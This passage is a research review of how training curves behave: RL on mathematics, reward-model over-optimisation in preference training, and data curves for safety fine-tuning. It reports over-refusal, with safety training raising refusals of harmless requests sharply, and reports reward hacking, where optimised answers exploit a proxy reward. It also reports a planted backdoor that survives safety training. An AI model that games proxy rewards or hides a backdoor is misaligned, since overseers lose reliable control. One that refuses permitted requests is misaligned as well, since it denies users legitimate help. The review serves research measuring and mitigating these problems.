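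The Elo result implies a log-sigmoid in win rate. A lead of D Elo points corresponds to odds of winning of 10^(D/400), so an extra 241 points multiplies the odds by four. If Elo is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then the odds of beating a fixed opponent are a power of compute, and the win rate is a log-sigmoid with a steepness of 241/400, or 0.60. The same agents therefore produce a straight line when one plots ratings and an S-curve when one plots win rates. This matters for language models too, because developers often compare them by win rate.

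Zheng and colleagues tested their lines much further out than the studies of language models did. They fitted data up to 10^17 FLOPs and trained agents with up to 100 times that compute. At ten times the fitted range, the line was 41 points too high in one game and 45 points too low in the other. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both. The agents performed as well as the line had predicted for slightly less than half the compute. This shortfall could be the beginning of a bend, or the settings may not have been ideal, because at the largest scale Zheng and colleagues tried only the configuration that their equations recommended.

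| Study | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate on held-out mathematics | GPU-hours within a run | Log-sigmoid |
| Tan and colleagues | Failure rate on held-out mathematics | FLOPs or examples within a run | Power law with a floor of zero |
| Shen and colleagues | Pass rate on chess puzzles or mathematics | Reinforcement learning FLOPs within a run | Log-linear |
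| Muse Spark, as cited by Cheng and colleagues | Score on training tasks | Steps | Log-linear |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo rating in games | Total FLOPs, best run at each budget | Log-linear |

### From step 200 to step 350

Cheng and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid and log-linear forms directly, and also proved that both approximate short stretches of a simplified run. They trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted both forms to the scores up to step 200 and then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Three of the five tests were on mathematics, one on coding and one on planning.

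The two forms were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. Cheng and colleagues report an average R² above 0.99 for both. This must be the R² for fits to the average of the five scores, since the R² for individual tests ranged from 0.845 to 0.987. Averaging reduces the noise from each test, so the average score looks more predictable than the score on any single test.

The runs separated after step 200. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems bent towards a plateau and the log-linear form increasingly overpredicted its scores. In both runs, forecasts were fairly reliable for the mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning.

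A developer could not have used the quality of the fit before step 200 to tell which form would predict later scores better. On the mathematics run, the log-sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five tests, but the log-linear form came closer to the later scores. On the run with coding problems, the log-linear form fitted the planning test slightly better (R² of 0.934 against 0.926), but the log-sigmoid predicted the later planning scores better.

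The fitted asymptotes were even less informative. For the mathematics run, the estimate for MATH500, a set of competition problems, hit the maximum allowed value of 100%. The estimate for the coding test did too, and the fitted curve's midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, although the data covered only a few thousand. A log-sigmoid with its midpoint that far beyond the data is effectively a straight line.

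Changing the horizontal axis could also move the asymptote a lot. In the run with coding problems, the model scored 36.7% on the coding test at step 200. The log-sigmoid's asymptote was almost 12 points higher, at 48.5%, when Cheng and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours, but only about one point higher, at 38.0%, when they measured it in steps. The logarithm of GPU-hours was almost a linear function of the logarithm of steps, so the two fits should have had nearly the same asymptote. The difference shows how weakly the data constrain it.

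These results agree with the evidence from the longer runs. Khatri and colleagues could estimate an asymptote because their fitting windows reached the part of the curve where learning slows. Most of the fits by Cheng and colleagues stop earlier, where a straight line often fits as well and has fewer constants to get wrong. A straight line is then reasonable for forecasting the next stretch of training, but the developer should expect it to fail at some point and cannot tell from the fit when it will.

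### What may carry over to safety

None of these curves measures safety. The ceiling of 61%, the midpoint of 2,542 hours and the steepness of 1.92 come from one recipe, one model and one set of mathematics problems. There is no reason to expect similar values for refusals or flattery.

The fitting problems are more general because they come from the equations and from noise. A safety curve that has not begun to flatten will also leave its asymptote almost undetermined. A power law fitted across a slow start will again tend to put the asymptote too far away, so the estimated floor for a rate of harmful answers will be too low. The best procedure also applies here, which is to fit the first part of a run, record the forecast, then continue training and compare the forecast with the result.

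Refusal accuracy can fall during a run while mathematics scores rise, so a mathematics curve cannot be used in place of a safety curve. Cheng and colleagues tested their models' refusals on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest before training and at step 200. On the mathematics run, the Qwen model's score on MATH500 rose from 75.5% to 87.4%, while its refusal accuracy fell from 29.4% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak and from 74.0% to 66.3% on WildGuardTest. Refusal accuracy also fell on both tests in the run with coding problems and in a mathematics run on Google's Gemma 3. Refusal was measured only twice per run, so these results cannot show the shape of the decline.

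Zheng and colleagues found that agents playing the game Craftax first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. They stopped even though fighting still earned some reward, and the overall rating kept rising. A safety behaviour that contributes only a little to the reward could disappear in the same way, without a visible dip in the reward curve.

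The 2-point margin that Khatri and colleagues allow for their ceiling would also be far too wide for safety. If a developer expects the rate of harmful answers to settle at 1%, that margin would cover every value from zero to 3%.

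## Preference-training experiments: curves that rise and then fall

Preference training often makes a model better and then worse, a pattern that a log-sigmoid, a power law or an exponential cannot fit. The proxy reward keeps rising, while the quality of the answers, judged by people or a gold reward model, peaks and then declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward no longer matches what people want.

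*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) produced an early curve of this kind from human judgements. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model and a range of penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Tracing such a curve precisely is expensive because every point requires many human judgements.

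### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made these curves cheap to measure by replacing the people with a large reward model. The experiment used GPT-3 models and had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, scored both answers, and the higher score counted as the preferred answer. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.
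3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They were the proxies.
4. The researchers optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and used the gold model to score the results.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the model. The other method, reinforcement learning, trains the model with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

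One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it had more chances to make a mistake and picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48.

### Two equations with a peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples, as ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. They set the starting model's reward to zero and fitted these equations:

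- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast gold reward rises early on and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
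|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain completely lost at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

An invented example shows how hard it can be to predict such a curve's peak from its early part. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e³, or about 20. Suppose a developer stops at d = 5. From d = 1 to d = 5, each further unit of d adds less gold reward than the one before: 0.65, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.37. This looks like ordinary diminishing returns, and an exponential with an asymptote fits it closely. The exponential in the table passes through the first three rows and stays within 0.02 of the true curve between them.

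| d | True gold reward | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 4.08 |
| 20 | 5.02 | 4.69 |
| 40 | 3.11 | 4.80 |
| 60 | −1.42 | 4.80 |

A developer who continued to d = 10 and then d = 20 would be falsely reassured, because the model would do slightly better than forecast. By d = 60 the model is worse than before training, while the exponential still predicts a gain of 4.80. In the PPO runs without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to steps, so the same rise and fall would appear on a plot of reward against steps.

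Even a developer who knows the right equation can't locate the peak precisely from the early part of the run. If the reward at d = 5 is measured exactly but the estimate of β is off by 0.03, the forecast peak moves from 20 to about 16 or 28, depending on the direction of the error. The exponential in the formula for the peak magnifies small errors in α/β.

### Why more optimisation can hurt

Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the curve fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 1 point above average, and one that scores 4 points above has an expected gold score 2 points above. Gold reward rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly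 to answers unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers are always better in those data, for example, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it was trained on.

These curves do not always peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the proxy still ranks all answers correctly, and choosing the top-scoring answer never does harm.

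Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under their assumptions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once for best-of-n and similar ways of choosing among samples. It can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who increases n and sees the reward rise and then clearly decline can stop there, because it will not rise again. The theorem doesn't cover training, where each update changes the answers the model produces next.

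### How well the equations predicted

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew. In the invented case, lowering β from just 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and more than doubles its height.

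Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n equation on new data. They chose it using data up to 1,000 samples, then collected data up to 60,000 samples, and its predictions held. Such advance predictions are rare in work on learning curves. But 60 times as many samples only raises d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extends the range of d by only about a third.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning equation is weaker. The equation extrapolated well from the early part of each run to the later part, but the researchers had already seen the complete runs when they chose it. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse. Replacing ln d with a small power of d worked, but it added a parameter and gave nearly the same curve. The logarithm is therefore a convenient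 description, and nobody has derived it from a theory of how models learn. No equation fitted the proxy reward satisfactorily.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to pass it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A limit on d that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed to be safe for another.

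### Training without a separate reward model

Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether over-optimisation still occurs when there is no separate proxy to exploit. The experiments applied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries.

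Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with a weak penalty often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The decline has a different source here. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss stays the same if the model raises or lowers the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. A model that gives each of them a probability of 50% therefore does as well as one that gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, which leaves a lot of room for this kind of drift.

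The reinforcement learning equation of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well, so the lower error is not good evidence for the equation's logarithm. The data support a curve that rises and then falls with d, but they don't show which of these two equations describes it better.

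The choice of curve matters for forecasting. In the invented case, a quadratic that starts at zero and passes through the true values at d = 3 and d = 5 is off by only 0.03 at d = 4, but it puts the peak at d = 7 instead of d = 20. Win rates from 256 prompts, the number in this study, have a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between curves are hard to see.

*RePO* (2025) gives another reason not to read much into the equation. The paper defines d as the average margin by which the model favours preferred answers, which is not a KL divergence, yet the same formula still fit the win rates well.

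### How much preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula in September 2026. In their simplified model, there is a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being a suitable reply to a given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and may move the model by a KL divergence of at most K. The gain in gold reward over the starting model is then at most

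σ × √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The bound combines two limits, the first of which comes from the divergence budget. The starting model chooses answers without regard to reward, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality from information theory limits the expected gain of any model within divergence K of it to K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

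The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt on average. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. However the developer uses the data, it can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable answer in them. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and minimising over t as before gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

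Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get within a constant factor of the bound. One way is to rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, then pick the highest-ranked suitable answer from a random subset as large as the divergence budget allows.

When the amount of data is the limit, doubling the bound requires raising 1 + 2pM to the fourth power. With p = 1%, increasing the bound from 3.03σ to 6.07σ requires going from about 5,000 comparisons to about 5 billion.

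The bound levels off but never falls, so it explains the early rise and the ceiling but not the decline. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, and optimising against that proxy never lowers expected gold reward. On this account, the decline comes from proxies that make poor use of their data, and better reward models could in principle make the curve level off instead of falling.

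To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on different amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount, they recorded the highest average gold reward the proxy could reach, either by best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples or by reweighting the same samples to imitate reinforcement learning.

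The peak gold reward rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² of 97% to 99% when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the rival forms compare as follows:

| Peak gold reward proportional to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but much weaker evidence against ln M. With clean labels, the difference in fit between √(ln M) and ln M was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, R² fell to about 95% to 96%, and ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two forms are hard to separate because √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. At 300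 million comparisons, ln M would predict a total gain about 14% larger than √(ln M) would.

The experiment also increased M only by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M rose from 600 to 300,000 as the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts more than the number of comparisons. The researchers did not train a language model against the proxies or collect human preferences, and they leave both to future work.

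### How far a gold reward model stands in for people

Unlike human labellers, a gold reward model is consistent, cheap and always available. Labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that this disagreement is just noise around one stable preference.

The source of preference labels can change the shape of the curve. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained models on preferences from three sources: people, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with added noise, and a single GPT-4 prompt. Win rates rose and then fell with people and with the noisy pool, but didn't fall with the single prompt. That prompt was unusually consistent and agreed with the majority of human annotators more often than the pool did. A simulated annotator can therefore match people well on individual comparisons and still produce the wrong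 curve. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to exploit. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found peaks with perfectly consistent labels.

Agreement with human judgement on ordinary answers is also weak evidence of agreement on optimised ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models agree with human judgement 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but over-optimisation happens on answers that ordinary comparison data don't contain. The gold model can misjudge those answers too. In the riddle about holes and water, the proxy finally picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 samples, and the gold model scored it above the correct answer, "A sponge".

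A more recent experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), raises the same doubt. The researchers trained models to write stories, using language models as judges, and rated the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. When the researchers asked a different model to compare stories from two kinds of training, the kind that the gold model usually favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Eighty comparisons are too few to confirm or overturn the gold model's ranking.

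The rise and fall is well established, because it also appears when people do the judging. But the equations, the values of α and β and the position of the peak come almost entirely from experiments in which models judge other models. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup doesn't capture the possibility that human labellers may prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs. A curve based on human labels could keep rising while the answers became more misleading.

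To find where human preference peaks, a developer can compare checkpoints directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) converts win rates between checkpoints into Elo ratings, so nobody has to give an absolute score. With 400 human comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is just small enough to detect that a later checkpoint beats an earlier one only 45% of the time.

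### Moving the peak

Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence, the usual defence against over-optimisation, didn't move the peak in their experiments. At any given KL divergence, gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the model stop moving away from its initial policy sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

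Stopping early gives up further improvement if the peak is still far away. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty in a form of DPO that keeps generating new answers to compare, and the weakest penalty gave the best gold ratings. Over these runs of about 260 steps, a strong penalty seems mainly to have limited the model's improvement.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more, because the proxy then learns about the answers that the model now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

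R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. In the invented example, four rounds would move the peak from d = 20 to d = 80 and raise its gold reward from 5 to 20.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original model was more reliable than continuing from one that had already been over-optimised, which often failed to recover.

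Another option is a larger reward model, or judge, and the old and new experiments largely agree on its effect. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally led to better stories, even when the judge was larger than the model in training. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how useful it was in training. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% partway through its own training to 82.3% at the end, yet the earlier version trained the better writer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but they led to lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. The models they trained also declined more after the peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for models trained with judges that answered at once.

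The size of the model being trained may also affect where the peak falls. Gao and colleagues found that two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found that, with the reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the 460 steps. The studies used different horizontal axes, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who picks a stopping step on a small model and reuses it on a larger one could train well past the peak.

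## Safety-training experiments: refusals, harmful answers and reward-seeking

There is much less evidence on how training changes safety behaviour than on how it changes mathematical performance. Khatri and colleagues tested their mathematics runs every 100 steps, whereas a typical safety study trains three or four models, each on a different amount of data, and reports one score per model. These studies measure safety directly, but their curves have so few points that several functional forms usually fit.

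### Four data sizes, three readings

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) studied how to repair models that become less safe when fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. Their method replaces some layers of the fine-tuned model with a blend of those layers and the matching layers of a second, safer model. To make the safer models, they trained four chat models on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The table gives the percentage of answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe.

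| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The top row is not a true zero, because the original chat models had already had safety training from their developers.

Djuhera and colleagues wanted to find the safest version of each model, not to fit a learning curve. They picked the version with the lowest score on the same benchmarks they later used to report their results. They don't report the number of test prompts, repeated runs or error bars. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes a model look safer than it is. If all four versions had a true rate of 8% and the test had 400 prompts, the lowest of the four scores would average about 6.6%.

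With 400 prompts, the drop for Qwen-2-7B from 15.5% to 6.8% would be about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. The later rise to 9.2% would be only 1.3 standard errors, and at least three readings fit the last three points:

- The rate stays at 7.8% from 500 examples onwards, which misses no point by much more than one standard error.
- The rate rises by 1.2 percentage points per 1,000 examples, which matches all three points to within 0.1.
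- The rate is still falling slowly, from 8.5% to 7%, and noise hides the fall. This misses no point by more than two standard errors.

At 10,000 examples, the plateau predicts 7.8%. The rising line predicts 18.2%, which happens to be the model's score before any of this training.

The other scores make pure noise less likely. On HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful prompts, Qwen-2-7B's score rose from 3.0% to 6.9% between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 3.1% to 5.4%. All four models' scores rose on both benchmarks over that step, although Llama-3.1-8B's rose by only 0.1 points. Each model's two scores come from a single training run, so the eight results are not independent, but they suggest that something made the Qwen models worse.

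The Qwen models may have deteriorated because they trained for too long, rather than because they had more data. Every run passed over its examples 10 times in batches of 32, so the number of updates grew with the dataset, from about 31 to about 781. If so, 2,500 examples with fewer passes might have given a better score.

Djuhera and colleagues also mixed the same four amounts of safety data into training on mathematics or medical questions. Across four models, two tasks and two benchmarks, none of the 16 curves rises at any step. On DirectHarm, Qwen-2-7B with mathematics training scored 19.5%, 17.5%, 15.7% and 13.7%, whereas the same model and collection of safety data gave a curve that turned upwards in the other experiment. Many steps in the 16 curves are so small that noise on a 400-prompt test should have reversed a few. The scores may therefore be less noisy than the calculation above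 assumes, perhaps because every version answered the same prompts. That would make the Qwen reversals more credible.

Other studies also differ on what extra safety data does. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the available attack examples made models about as safe as training on all of them, which looks like a plateau. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into mathematics training and found that a small amount from one dataset greatly reduced successful attacks, but more of it sometimes increased them again. The paper suggests the model may have overfitted to the few kinds of risk in that dataset. If so, more varied examples might have kept reducing successful attacks.

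### Starting without safety training

A model with no previous safety training shows more of the curve. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) taught base models to follow instructions using 52,000 conversations mixed with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 safety examples. They tested the models on HEx-PHI before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data, either Alpaca (general instructions) or SAMSum (conversations to summarise). The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, using the randomly chosen sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples for those two sizes.

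| Safety examples | Immediately | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

A power law with a floor of zero, 63.3% / (1 + 1.92x), where x is the number of examples in thousands, fits the immediate scores well. It passes through the first two points and predicts 6.0% and 4.0% for the others. An exponential with a floor of 5% fits less closely but still tolerably. It misses each of the last two points by about 1.6 percentage points, or 1.3 standard errors if the test had 300 prompts, a number consistent with the reported percentages. For 30,000 examples, the power law predicts 1.1% harmful answers and the exponential predicts 5%.

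The larger Llama-2-13B had immediate scores of 71.0%, 28.7%, 11.3% and 9.0%. An exponential with a floor of about 10% fits these scores, and so does a power law with a floor of zero and an exponent of 0.7. For 30,000 examples, the exponential predicts about 10% and the power law 3.3%.

The sizes also jump from zero to 1,000 examples, and most of the improvement happens between those two sizes. A sudden drop at 300 examples would produce the same table as a smooth decline, so these data can't show whether safety training works gradually.

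The scores after further fine-tuning follow a different curve. The first 1,000 safety examples lowered the immediate rate by 42 points, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca the model was no safer than one trained with no safety examples. Going from 5,000 to 7,774 examples lowered the immediate rate by only 3 points but the rate after Alpaca by 9 points. A developer who checked only the immediate scores could stop collecting data just as additional examples were starting to give lasting protection. This matches the difference between the two safety studies in the first section, where protection against later fine-tuning also took far more examples.

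### Are 1,000 examples enough?

The idea that alignment needs very little data became prominent in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues trained a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and found that it followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the learning curve should flatten after a small number of examples.

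Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that this evidence came mainly from judges comparing chatbot answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, D:

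accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Instruction following was less predictable than the other tasks.

Their study of errors explains how both sides could be right. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining as the data grew. The results also depended on how answers were judged. On grade-school mathematics, a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of problems, and one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%.

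The results are good evidence that reasoning keeps improving after 1,000 examples, but weak evidence for the power law. Like the log-linear form, the power law has no ceiling. With an exponent of 0.1, a model that scores 50% after 1,000 examples would reach 100% after about a million. The researchers also tested at most about six data sizes per task, including zero, where the formula always gives an accuracy of zero. None of the tests measured safety.

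In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the dispute persists because terms such as "knowledge" are vague. They measure a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use the pretrained model's weights without adding to its length, but any training data, extra weights or prompts it contains count. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that pretrained models make short programs sufficient for many difficult tasks. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some of these tasks.

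This definition separates the question of whether a short program can reach a high score from whether the score would keep rising with more data, which the earlier debate combined. The answer to both can be yes, so a rising learning curve doesn't refute this form of the hypothesis, and finding a short program doesn't show that the curve has flattened.

The error analysis is the most useful part of this work for safety. Opening an answer with a refusal may be easy to learn, like a format, whereas recognising an unfamiliar harmful request may require many varied examples. The Llama-2-7B results are consistent with this conjecture. With 1,000 safety examples, the model gave far fewer harmful answers but still answered more than a fifth of harmful prompts.

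### Harmful answers and refusals

The rate of harmful answers and the rate of refusals can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training run. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data for five epochs (passes through the data) and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. They used one automatic judge, Llama Guard, to count harmful answers and another, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, to count compliance, meaning answers that fulfilled the request instead of refusing it.

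For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on Alpaca, harmful answers became less common between the first and last epochs while compliance became more common overall. The model could therefore seem to be getting safer or less safe, depending on the measure. Both trends could be real, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with harmless information or an explanation of the risks. But small models write more incoherent answers, which the judges may misclassify. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models.

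Incoherent answers can create a false safety trend. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and it began answering safety questions the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% at the most accurate checkpoint, but much of that increase may reflect Llama Guard's mistakes. A developer can catch this by reading a sample of the answers.

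The choice of prompts also matters. After training on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on another set of clearly harmful prompts. The general trend over epochs was similar on both sets, so in this case the choice of prompts affected the curve's level more than its shape.

Refusal rates also don't measure how harmful the remaining answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests but sometimes gave more toxic answers when they didn't refuse. Tests can also miss a behaviour if they lack the prompt that sets it off. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Training removed the backdoor quickly when the trigger was known, but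 at four of the five sizes it survived safety training that didn't include the trigger. Refusal rates on prompts without the trigger could therefore improve throughout training while the backdoor remained.

Training that reduces harmful answers can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models on adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, depending on how the researchers chose the prompts. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. For harmless requests that resembled attacks, refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84%.

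Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are attacks like those in the benchmark and the rest are plain harmless requests. The training would prevent about 9 harmful answers and cause about 2,900 unnecessary refusals. That might be acceptable if the attackers wanted help with a biological weapon, but not if most wanted rude jokes.

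Adding the two error rates together can produce a curve with a minimum, even if one rate only falls and the other only rises. In an invented example, harmful answers start at 40% and halve with every 1,000 safety examples, while refusals of harmless requests start at zero and rise by 2 percentage points per 1,000. The sum of the two rates falls from 40 points to about 10.5 after 4,000 examples, then climbs to 14.3 after 7,000. Gold reward also peaks in preference training, but there the model is exploiting a proxy, and this example has no proxy to exploit. The best point depends on how much weight the developer gives each error, so it makes sense to plot the two rates separately.

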